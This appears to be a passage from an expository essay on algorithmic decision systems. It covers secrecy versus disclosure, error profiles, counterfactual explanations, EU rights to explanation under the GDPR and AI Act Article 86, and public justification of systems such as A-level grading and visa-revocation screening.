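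In both models the applicants face a single rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who apply one after another and know only past rules, as when universities publish earlier cut-off scores. They find that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker can make about ten times as many mistakes. This is a worst case, and it assumes that some fixed rule would have made no mistakes.

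*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives defenders of secrecy further support. In its model, a regulator makes the firm publish a range of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, an employer might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Cautious applicants have to prepare for both, which favours those who are already good at both. Accuracy is generally highest somewhere between full disclosure and complete secrecy, and in some settings it exceeds what any rule of the same simple kind could achieve if nobody tried to influence the result. But for a given rule, widening the published range never reduces the effort that qualified people need to be sure of passing, and may increase it.

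These studies undermine the assumption that hiding a rule generally protects its accuracy. A controlling actor who cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should be able to say which facts people would change, how easily they could change them, and why the result would be undeserved.

### What trade secrecy protects

American law broadly treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. The law forbids misappropriation, for example by an employee who takes a formula to a rival firm, but it allows rivals to invent the same formula independently or work it out by taking the product apart. Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure ordered by the government is never misappropriation. They judge disclosure requirements by whether they would discourage useful innovation.

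A controlling actor might keep the mechanism secret because developing a good system costs money. If competitors can copy the system for nothing and undercut the developer, fewer firms will pay to develop one. Secrecy gives the developer time to recover the investment.

Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument but think it fits decision systems badly. Inventions that cost more to develop usually take longer to copy, so the protection roughly matches the investment. Competitors can buy and examine most products, but not a credit-scoring system, whose results are scattered among thousands of people. The company may also have the only data needed to build a similar system, and may have collected them cheaply through its other business. Secrecy can then protect a system for far longer than its cost would justify.

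The argument for secrecy is weaker still when the public has already paid for the system's development. If a government agency orders a custom-made system, the price can cover the cost of development. If the agency builds the system itself, it has no competitors. A vendor has a better claim to secrecy when it sells an agency a standard product that it also offers to other customers.

Companies have also learned to stall requests for embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret, according to the legal scholars Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, whom Cofone and Strandburg cite. That claim is hard to justify for error rates, because learning that a rival's model wrongly refuses 12% of qualified applicants does not help anyone build a copy of it.

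The dispute over UnitedHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, shows how much people can learn from such facts. Cofone reports a US Senate finding that the company's refusals of care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it introduced the tool. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than nine in ten. The company could have disclosed all these figures without revealing any code. It resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board.

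### Why someone else should judge the claim

Cofone and Strandburg use an idea from economics to explain the problem. A *principal* relies on an *agent* to act for her, as a homeowner relies on an estate agent to sell her house. The agent knows more than she does about the work and may have interests of his own.

They begin by arguing that organisations that make important decisions about people are partly agents of the public. This is clear enough for a benefits office. They extend it to private lenders, landlords and employers because laws on matters such as discrimination and consumer protection make these firms responsible for deciding in ways the public has chosen. A bank manager might reply that she works for the shareholders and merely obeys the law. Even if she is right, the rest of the argument holds, because it requires only that the bank has duties to the people it decides about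 and that outsiders cannot easily see whether it fulfils them.

The organisation's interests can diverge from the public's when the system is being designed. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by unfairly rejecting some of them, but those applicants may lose a lot. Officials also have reason to focus on mistakes that others will notice. They may be blamed for releasing a defendant who commits another crime, but few people hear about a defendant they detained unnecessarily. Automation does not remove these incentives. Amazon developed a CV-screening tool using data from its own past hiring, and the tool put women at a disadvantage because the biased choices had moved from individual hiring decisions into its design.

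An organisation that reveals a poor design risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, while most of the benefits of disclosure go to other people. It therefore has an incentive to overstate the danger that people will game the system and the value of its secrets. Its managers may sincerely believe these claims, but they would be unlikely to admit it if they wanted secrecy in order to keep cutting corners.

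Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decisions about disclosure should not be left to the organisation. They think its warnings about disclosure deserve to be taken seriously, but somebody else has to weigh them. In Bovens's terms, withholding information is itself conduct that an actor should have to justify to a forum.

### The error profile as a trigger

A forum needs evidence to judge a claim to secrecy, and that evidence should not reveal the secret. Cofone and Strandburg propose the *error profile*, which shows how often a system errs in each direction and for each group. For all socially important decisions, they would require an error profile, the outcomes for each group, and an account of how the organisation estimated the errors. If the organisation could not produce an error profile, a regulator might forbid it to keep using the system.

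The pattern of errors affects how seriously they would take each reason for secrecy:

| Pattern of errors | What it suggests about the design | Gaming as a reason for secrecy | Trade secrecy as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind in any group | Self-serving choices are unlikely | Usually weak, because accurate rules are hard to fake | At its strongest, though not unlimited |
| Many errors of both kinds | Self-serving choices are likely, unless a rough rule is good enough for the purpose | Weak, because people who adapt may well be correcting mistakes | Weak, because there is little innovation to protect |
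| A moderate number, similar across groups | Unclear | Plausible if the organisation can show that gaming is likelier than correction | Sometimes plausible |
| A moderate number, much worse for a disadvantaged group | Self-serving choices are likely | Usually outweighed by the need to fix the disparity | Usually outweighed for the same reason |

If the figures showed a worrying pattern, the forum would presume that the organisation had put its own interests first, and the organisation would have to explain the pattern. A good explanation could end the matter. Otherwise the forum could order further disclosure in stages, requiring more detail whenever a stage revealed more problems.

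The organisation must have a chance to rebut the presumption, because uneven errors can be justified. Criminal courts, at least in principle, would rather let ten guilty people go free than punish one innocent person. Cofone and Strandburg think refusing food aid to a family that needs it is almost certainly worse than giving it to a family that does not. A food-aid system should therefore make more mistakes in the claimants' favour than against them.

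### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a benefits agency uses a secret model to decide claims. Independent reviewers examine random samples of eligible and ineligible claimants from two groups and compare their conclusions with the agency's decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 30 (3%) | 120 (12%) |
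| Ineligible claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, wrongly paid | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |

The agency made 170 mistakes in 4,000 cases, so it could truthfully claim to be nearly 96% accurate. But it was four times as likely to refuse an eligible person in group B as one in group A. If it had refused eligible people in group B at group A's rate, 90 more eligible people in the sample would have received their money. Of the people it refused, about one in 34 in group A was eligible, compared with one in nine in group B.

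The agency also made 150 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful payments. If Cofone and Strandburg are right about food aid, and this benefit is similar, the agency made the worse kind of error more often.

Chance does not easily explain the difference between the groups. With samples of this size, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 7 to 11 percentage points. If the reviewers had looked at only 100 eligible people in each group and found 3 wrongful refusals in one and 12 in the other, the interval would be about 2 to 16 points, and the agency could more reasonably ask for a larger sample.

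None of these figures reveals which facts the model uses, how much each one counts or where the cut-off lies, so a dishonest claimant would not know which answer to change. A competitor would learn how well the model works but not how to build it.

However, the figures cannot show why the groups differ. Employers of people in group B might report wages late, the model might treat frequent changes of address as suspicious, or staff might overrule the model more often for one group. The figures also don't prove unlawful discrimination, and they depend on the reviewers' judgement. If the reviewers shared the model's biases, the real gap could be larger.

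The figures are also hard to use for judging the agency's fear of gaming, because they describe a system that is already secret. Wrongful payments might be rare because the system is hard to cheat, or because secrecy prevents cheating. Cofone and Strandburg think that a low number of wrongful payments makes the agency's concern more plausible, since it has evidently tried to avoid them. They also think that a high number of wrongful refusals leaves room for eligible people to use disclosed information to correct errors. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether disclosure would lead to more cheating or more corrections.

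It does give the agency something to explain. If the agency blames late wage records, it could test this by publishing separate figures for claimants whose records were complete. If their rate of wrongful refusals was 3% in both groups, the figures would support the explanation, and the agency could tell people to send in their payslips. An honest claimant who did so would be correcting an error. If the gap remained, the agency would have to disclose more, perhaps to an inspector in confidence.

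### The best case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend in fraud detection and security. Suppose a tax authority selects returns for audit by looking for a particular combination of deductions. A cheat who knew the combination could rearrange his false claims with almost no effort, without becoming any more honest. All four conditions for gaming would hold. The authority could not take the information back, and it might need months to find another rule. In airport security, one mistake could kill people. Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping a gameable rule secret is sometimes the best option, because a rule that was both accurate and hard to game would be too difficult or expensive to devise.

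Defenders of secrecy can also challenge the proposed test. Cofone and Strandburg's claim that publishing error profiles raises no legitimate concern about gaming seems too strong for fraud detection. If the tax authority announced that it missed most fraud by small cash businesses, some cheats would set up such a business. The authority would have good reason to show these figures only to an overseer. The same worry hardly arises for figures broken down by sex or ethnicity, which people cannot easily change to avoid an audit. Error profiles are also harder to produce for fraud detection, because the authority has no record of the fraud it misses. It would have to audit a random sample of the returns that its model had passed.

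But secrecy may not work well against determined cheats. The paper that named strategic classification warned that rules can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results, as Ghalme and colleagues point out. A criminal group that files hundreds of false claims can see which ones succeed, while an honest person who files one claim learns very little. Secrecy could disadvantage honest people while only delaying organised cheats. Whether it does depends on how much each group can find out, which simulations of loan applicants cannot settle.

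The case for secrecy may justify hiding the signals that a system looks for and the cut-offs it uses, at least while they remain in use, but not how often it points to the wrong people or places. Cofone and Strandburg cite an investigation of PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. The investigation found that 99.4% to 99.9% of the program's predictions were false alarms, depending on the crime. Publishing these figures shows that the tool is poor without telling burglars which streets the police will watch.

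### What can be released at low risk

Outside the special cases in fraud detection and security, Cofone and Strandburg's analysis suggests that a controlling actor can usually publish:

- outcomes and error rates for each group, and how it calculated them
- what the designers built the system to predict or achieve
- where the training data came from and how well they represent the people affected
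- what the system is meant to be used for, and where it works badly
- how the organisation tested the system and how it monitors and updates it
- factors that people cannot change, or can change only by becoming more eligible.

Revealing exact weights and cut-offs is riskier when they concern facts that people can easily change. Source code and detailed training data may be valuable to competitors. The organisation might reveal these only to a court, an auditor or a regulator.

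A general description is useful only if people can check it or act on it. An employer may announce that its hiring algorithm follows a principle of fairness, but applicants cannot tell from this whether the training data favoured one group. A lender could tell applicants that it counts late payments from the past three years without saying how much each one lowers their score. They would then know what to work on, and could benefit from the information only by paying on time.

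## Explaining a decision to the person affected without revealing the model

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know how close she came to approval and what would have changed the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of how her data would have had to differ for the decision to change.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 a year, and would have offered it at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that explanations can do this without describing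 the model's internal logic.

### Finding the nearest approval

Suppose a lender uses this invented formula and approves anyone who scores at least 6:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 4

Lena earns €2,000 a month and has missed one payment. She scores 4 − 3 + 4 = 5, so the lender refuses her. The lender would have accepted her if she had earned €2,500, which would have given her a score of 6, or if she had missed no payments, which would have given her 8.

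Anyone at the lender could work this out by hand. For a neural network with millions of weights, a computer has to search for the answer. When developers train a model, they keep the past cases fixed and adjust the weights until the model's outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, the lender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data until the output changes. Wachter and colleagues write the task as:

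minimise over *x′*, and maximise over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

- *x* is the person's real data (for Lena, an income of 2 and one missed payment).
- *x′* is the altered data that the computer is looking for.
- *f* is the model with its weights fixed, so *f*(*x′*) is the score for the altered data.
- *y′* is the score the person needs, here 6.
- *d* is a measure of how far the altered data are from the real data.
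- *λ* is a number that sets how much it matters to hit the target score.

The first part of the expression is large when the score is far from the target, and the second is large when the altered data are far from the real ones. The computer starts with a small *λ*, finds the best *x′*, and repeats the search with larger values of *λ* until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose only Lena's income may change, and *d* is the change in thousands of euros. If *λ* is 1, the best answer is an income of €2,375, which gives a score of 5.75. If *λ* is 10, it is €2,487.50, which gives 5.975. As *λ* grows, the answer approaches €2,500.

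When several facts can change, the lender has to compare changes in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that feature's *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all features of |real value − altered value| ÷ MAD

To calculate the MAD for income, the lender finds the median income in its data, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This measure also tends to produce answers that are easier to explain because they alter only a few facts.

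If the search allows fractions of a missed payment, the result might be that Lena should have missed two-thirds of a payment, since that also gives a score of 6. The lender can avoid this by running the search separately for each whole number of missed payments. The expression also penalises scores above the target, so with missed payments set to zero, the search would lower Lena's income to €1,000 to bring her score back to 6. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold should penalise only scores below it.

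Wachter and colleagues met similar problems when they tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores. Even this small network had 941 weights. For each of five students, they looked for changes to the inputs that would have led to an average prediction. With a cruder measure of distance, the method produced fractional and negative values for race. When they allowed only the two values in the data, "white" and "black", it produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student whose real average was 2.7.

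With the MAD measure, the answers became sensible. For example, one Black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. The answers for both Black students included a change of race, while those for the three white students did not. This would show someone who had never seen the weights that race affected the predictions. It would not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, as the paper notes, but it would give the students a reason to ask questions.

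### What a person can do with the answer

Lena can use either explanation without seeing the formula. If the lender tells her that an income of €2,500 would have been enough, she can look for better-paid work or wait for a pay rise before applying again. If it tells her that the missed payment made the difference, and she has never missed one, she knows which record to correct. Wachter and colleagues see helping people find such errors as an important use of counterfactuals.

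If Lena did miss the payment, she cannot undo it, so this explanation leaves her nothing to do except perhaps wait for the record to expire.

The advice about income holds only for the current model, and the lender might change its formula before Lena returns. The method also assumes that each fact can change independently of the others. Lena might have to change jobs to earn €2,500, and a more complicated model might count a recent job change against her. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and explain, though they suggest that an explanation could combine a change in income with a change in career.

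Lena also would not learn why the lender treats one missed payment as seriously as €1,500 less in monthly income. She could correct her record or try to meet the rule, but she would have little basis for objecting to the rule itself. Making such objections possible is part of what Vredenburgh wants explanations to do.

### Who chooses the explanation

Both explanations of Lena's refusal are true, so somebody has to decide which to give her. The choice can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose the MAD is 1 for both missed payments and income in thousands of euros. The income change that would get Lena approved is then at a distance of 0.5, and removing her missed payment is at a distance of 1, so she would hear about her income. If other applicants' incomes were more alike, with a MAD of 0.25, the income change would be at a distance of 2 and she would hear about the missed payment instead,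 even though neither she nor the formula had changed.

The lender may also prefer one explanation for its own reasons. If it knows its payment records contain many errors, it can avoid complaints by telling people only about their income. Each letter would be accurate, but Lena might spend a year trying to earn more when she could have corrected an error in her payment records in an afternoon.

The law school example shows how a selective explanation can hide discrimination. The researchers ran the search once with each value for race and kept the closer answer. A school could instead keep race fixed and tell the Black students only that they needed a higher exam score. That would also be true, but it would give them no hint that race had affected the prediction.

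Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the smallest change that would have altered the decision is not always the most useful one to know. Giving several would make it harder to steer people but would also reveal more about the model.

### How much the answers give away

Counterfactuals can reveal a simple rule surprisingly quickly. Suppose the lender tells Lena that with one missed payment she needed an income of exactly €2,500. Omar earns €3,000 and has missed two payments, so he scores 4, and the lender tells him that he needed €4,000. If they compare letters and guess that the formula is a straight line, they can see that each missed payment raises the required income by €1,500:

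required income = €1,000 + €1,500 × missed payments

They can now predict the lender's decision for anyone, which is what a competitor or a cheat would most want to do. For example, an applicant with no missed payments needs €1,000 a month, and one with three needs €5,500. They still don't know the exact formula, because doubling every number in it, including the pass mark, would produce the same decisions.

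Two letters are enough here because the formula uses two facts and the letters give exact points on the line. If Omar had also missed only one payment, his letter would have added nothing, because it would have given the same point as Lena's. A straight-line formula with 12 facts would generally take 12 suitably different letters, and a neural network, whose boundary can bend, could take far more. A lender can also reveal less by rounding the figures, or by telling Lena that she would have passed with no missed payments, without saying by how much.

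The risk of explaining a decision with precise counterfactuals depends on how easily people could game the rule. Such counterfactuals are a poor choice for fraud detection, even though they don't include the model's weights.

### Whether explanations help in practice

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 participants. Participants saw an AI system's decisions about drinking and driving or about chemical safety, with explanations that were either counterfactual ("if you had...") or causal ("because you..."). They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but these did not make them any better at predicting the system's decisions. In another experiment, participants made their own decisions about the cases, and counterfactual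 explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is an unreliable way to judge it, because a person may feel that she understands a system better and still be no better at predicting what it will do.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about imaginary loan decisions. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people more likely to think the applicant had received fair information, while the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement.

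The participants valued being able to challenge a decision as well as having it explained, which fits the distinction between knowledge and accountability. But the study measured how fair people thought the process was, and nobody in either study had to overturn a real refusal. To find out whether counterfactuals help people do that, researchers would need to compare how often people appeal, and how often they win, with and without them.

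### What the EU court requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, in the case about CK's phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does contain such a right.

The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The GDPR gives people the right to contest decisions made solely by automated means, and the court reasoned that they cannot use this right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Because the explanation must describe what actually happened, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference the Vienna court finds between the score it sent CK and the profile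 that led to the refusal.

Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much a change in CK's data would have altered the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something similar. But a single counterfactual probably would not meet the court's standard. If Lena's lender told her only what income she needed, she would not learn that it had also used her payment record.

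If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It can allow full or partial disclosure, but it should not withhold everything. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that rule because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

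This arrangement takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. It also lets a judge compare the explanation with confidential evidence that CK cannot see. Without this check, a company could give her a simple, convincing explanation that was false. But somebody has to enforce the procedure, and the city of Vienna had declined to do that for CK.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

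The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including some credit scores. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person plays a real part. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

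Article 86 of the Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include those for assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone in CK's position could use it to ask the phone operator for an explanation, as well as the scoring company. The operator is the one that knows what it did with the score. But Lena might have no such right, because a simple formula that people wrote by hand may not count as an AI system under the Act.

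The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears from the text to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it is difficult to say whether people can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the postponement does not mention it.

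But a deployer has two arguments against this. The first is that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is itself in Section 1 of Chapter III, so until that rule applies, there are legally no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A claimant might reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so everyone can already tell which systems it means, and that lawmakers chose to postpone three sections but not this right.

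The other argument concerns older systems. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as an exemption from the high-risk requirements. The legal text is broader. It limits when "this Regulation" applies, which could exclude Article 86 as well. If courts read it that way, a bank could keep using an unchanged scoring system after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

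Article 86 is formally in force, but anyone who relies on it now will probably face a dispute. The GDPR right is safer to use if the decision was fully automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this may limit its practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information provided under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

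### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but it allows exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract. The European Commission has proposed changing how this necessity test works. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that a company could then justify automated decisions simply because it had designed its service to depend on them. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that opposes the proposal.

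None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to agree its own before the two can negotiate (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times). For now, the existing rules still apply, as interpreted by the CJEU.

The Council's text would also make it easier to refuse some requests for personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to harm the organisation. This might stop a competitor from using repeated requests to map a lender's dividing line. It should not affect Lena if she asks once about her own refusal, even if she and Omar compare their letters. But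 a company might accuse a campaign group of abuse for helping hundreds of people ask the same question, and the outcome would depend largely on how strictly courts required the company to prove bad intent.

### Whether counterfactuals give the state more power

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that when governments use algorithms to make decisions about citizens, counterfactual explanations can increase the state's power over the people they are supposed to help.

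Defenders of counterfactual explanations say that such explanations protect a person's agency over time. People need to make long-term plans, and an unexplained refusal can upset those plans without showing any way to recover. Someone who knows what they must change can start planning again. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual gives a person more *power to* get what they want, but she worries that it also gives the state more *power over* that person, because the state can now change what the person does.

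She argues that a counterfactual tells the person affected what to do but not the full reasons, or how reliable the procedure is, so the person has to take the advice on authority. Somebody has also chosen that advice from many possible answers. If officials choose what they think is best for the person, they are being paternalistic. If they let a computer pick the smallest change, they may ignore how hard that change would be for the person. The person cannot tell whether the choice serves their interests, and has little choice but to comply if they badly need the outcome.

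Pamuk illustrates this with child protection. Authorities already use systems such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. She imagines such a system producing instructions that parents must follow to keep their child. These might include keeping appointments and cleaning the house, but also stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving. Few parents would dare to refuse, even if the instructions made no sense to them. Since poor families are disproportionately involved with child protection services, Pamuk thinks this would become a form of social control over them.

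A social worker could make the same demands, but parents could ask her why, argue with her and explain their circumstances. Pamuk adds that people who follow the advice make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. But compliance improves accuracy only when the change people make affects the outcome the algorithm predicts. If a parent moves house because the algorithm associates her area with danger, and the move doesn't make the child safer, the algorithm will underestimate the risk.

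The state could already take these parents' child before it explained anything, and keeping them ignorant of its criteria would leave them just as vulnerable and less able to respond. This does not fully answer Pamuk, because an official who gives no explanation can punish parents but cannot easily direct how they live. A counterfactual lets her get them to move house without ordering them to or showing that the move is necessary.

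A better reply is that most of this extra power arises because no one checks which advice is given. The state could offer several options, explain how it chose them, and let parents propose alternatives to someone with authority to accept them. Pamuk herself says that a complete set of counterfactuals need not create the problem, but existing methods usually produce only a few. The objection is also weaker where people can go elsewhere. If Lena dislikes the advice, she can apply to another lender, unless every lender uses the same score.

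However, offering more options reveals more of the rule. The lender could avoid steering Lena altogether by telling her the required income for every number of missed payments, but this would also reveal its entire dividing line. An organisation that wants to keep its rule secret therefore has to leave some options out, and someone independent should check which ones.

More options would still not satisfy a parent who thinks her address should not count at all. Pamuk objects that counterfactuals present a refusal as something for the individual to fix and leave the system's criteria unquestioned. To challenge those criteria, the parent needs the officials who chose them to publicly justify the whole system.

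## What the public needs to know about those who run the system

Pamuk calls such a public defence a *system-level justification*. In it, officials explain what a decision system is for, what standards it should meet, who gains from it, who bears its burdens and errors, and who is responsible for the choices behind it. They have to defend the entire decision process, including the data, the algorithm, the rule that turns a score into a decision, the staff and the results.

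### What officials have to justify

Pamuk distinguishes five things that people might ask a government to justify:

1. the decision about a particular person
2. the algorithm or rule behind it
3. the target that the designers chose for the system
4. the way they trained the system to meet that target, and how well it does so
5. its effects on different groups and on society.

Counterfactual explanations and technical disclosures deal with the first two. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three.

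One of her examples is the algorithm the UK government used to assign A-level grades, which determine university places, after it cancelled the exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm combined each school's past results with its students' earlier exam results and their rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

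One of these students might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher rank in her class. A list of the variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether this was a mistake or a deliberate choice. The government's account of its aims was more useful. The government said it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. People could see from this why a strong student at a school with weak past results would suffer, and could object that it was unfair. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned.

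Pamuk stresses that the algorithm broke no law. People objected on political grounds, because it favoured private schools over state schools. The case was easier than most because people had written the algorithm's rules by hand and could trace each effect back to a choice. Officials may be unable to trace every effect of a machine-learning system in this way, but they can still say what target they chose and measure who lost out.

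### Why non-experts must be able to follow it

A system can be hard to understand because it has too many rules for anyone to follow, or because its rules are clear but make no sense. Suppose a child-protection tool raises a family's risk score because of the parents' shopping habits. Disclosing how the tool works could show the parents this link without explaining why their shopping should count against them. Officials may not know either, but they can tell the parents what the tool is meant to predict, how often it wrongly flags a family, and why they consider that error rate acceptable.

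Technical disclosure also gives power to the people who can interpret it. A common way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. Someone must decide which parts to imitate closely, and that person may work for the company that sold the system. Pamuk thinks the public then depends on experts who are not accountable to it.

Pamuk uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as an example. The Pennsylvania county that runs it has been unusually open. It published data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch its staff at work. Academics have since disagreed about the results. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found that its predictions had racial disparities and that staff lessened these because they mistrusted the tool. Pamuk objects that county officials have not defended their aims and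 trade-offs in a public forum that reaches the families concerned.

A public hearing could consider whether the county should score families using records from homelessness and mental health services at all. Parents can have a view on that without training in statistics. The hearing would not settle which study is right.

### Who sets the standards

Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *forensic accountability*, somebody measures conduct against existing rules, as a court does. In *agent-centred accountability*, an agent answers to the principal it works for, and the principal can decide what counts as good work. Pamuk thinks governments owe the public the second kind when they introduce an algorithmic system, because it creates winners and losers much as a new budget or a change in welfare benefits would. Officials should therefore justify the system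 by appealing to values that citizens hold, and citizens should be able to reject that justification through hearings, protests and elections.

This goes further than asking whether a system is legal, but it also makes the result depend on politics. Pamuk accepts that a justification achieves little without a critical public and some way to punish officials. The problem is harder when the people affected are a minority or have no vote.

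### "Catch and Revoke"

The US State Department launched a policy called "Catch and Revoke" on 6 March 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. As Pamuk describes it, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other groups that the US government designates as terrorist, and the department cancels the visas of students whose posts show such signs. The department reportedly cancelled 1,400 visas in the policy's first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal records check. It did not show students the evidence or explain what part AI had played.

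Pamuk imagines what each kind of explanation would offer:

| Kind of explanation | What the government might disclose | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The student would have kept her visa if she had removed two phrases from her posts | Other students could avoid those phrases |
| Technical disclosure | The type of language model, and the phrases that count most | Experts could look for signs of bias, such as verses from the Quran counting against people |
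| System-level justification | How officials defined "terrorist" and "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used for training, how the tool affects different nationalities, and how they weigh a wrongly cancelled visa against a missed sympathiser | The public could challenge the definitions, the unequal treatment and the cost to free speech |

In this case the counterfactual would do harm, because it would show foreign students what not to say. Full knowledge of the mechanism would not answer the main objection either. Even if the tool identified its target posts without error, anyone who thinks a government may not punish people for lawful speech would object as strongly as before.

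Courts can consider that objection without examining the tool. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the government's efforts to target noncitizens at universities violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Intercept (2025) reported on the ruling in October and said the exact tools the government was using were still unknown.

That month a group of labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers, brought a separate case about the monitoring itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says their complaint alleges that the government uses AI to search visa holders' social media for views it dislikes, and that this has frightened citizens as well as noncitizens and made it harder for the unions to associate with their members. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions rely on the First Amendment and the law that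 governs how federal agencies act, and want the court to declare the programme unlawful and stop it.

A federal judge in New York refused the government's request to dismiss the case, Clough (2026) reported on 2 October 2026. The judge found that immigration law does not bar the case because the unions are not contesting any particular person's deportation. The unions can continue, but the ruling does not settle whether the programme is lawful.

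The case shows a limit of Pamuk's proposal, because visa holders cannot vote in federal elections. Officials could justify the policy in full, persuade most voters and go on cancelling visas. Pamuk regards political accountability as a supplement to court cases about rights, and a court may be the only forum that has to hear people without a vote.

### How WISeR works

CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma. For several years he had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. On a trip in February 2026 he learned that he now needed approval first, so he had to come back about a month later.

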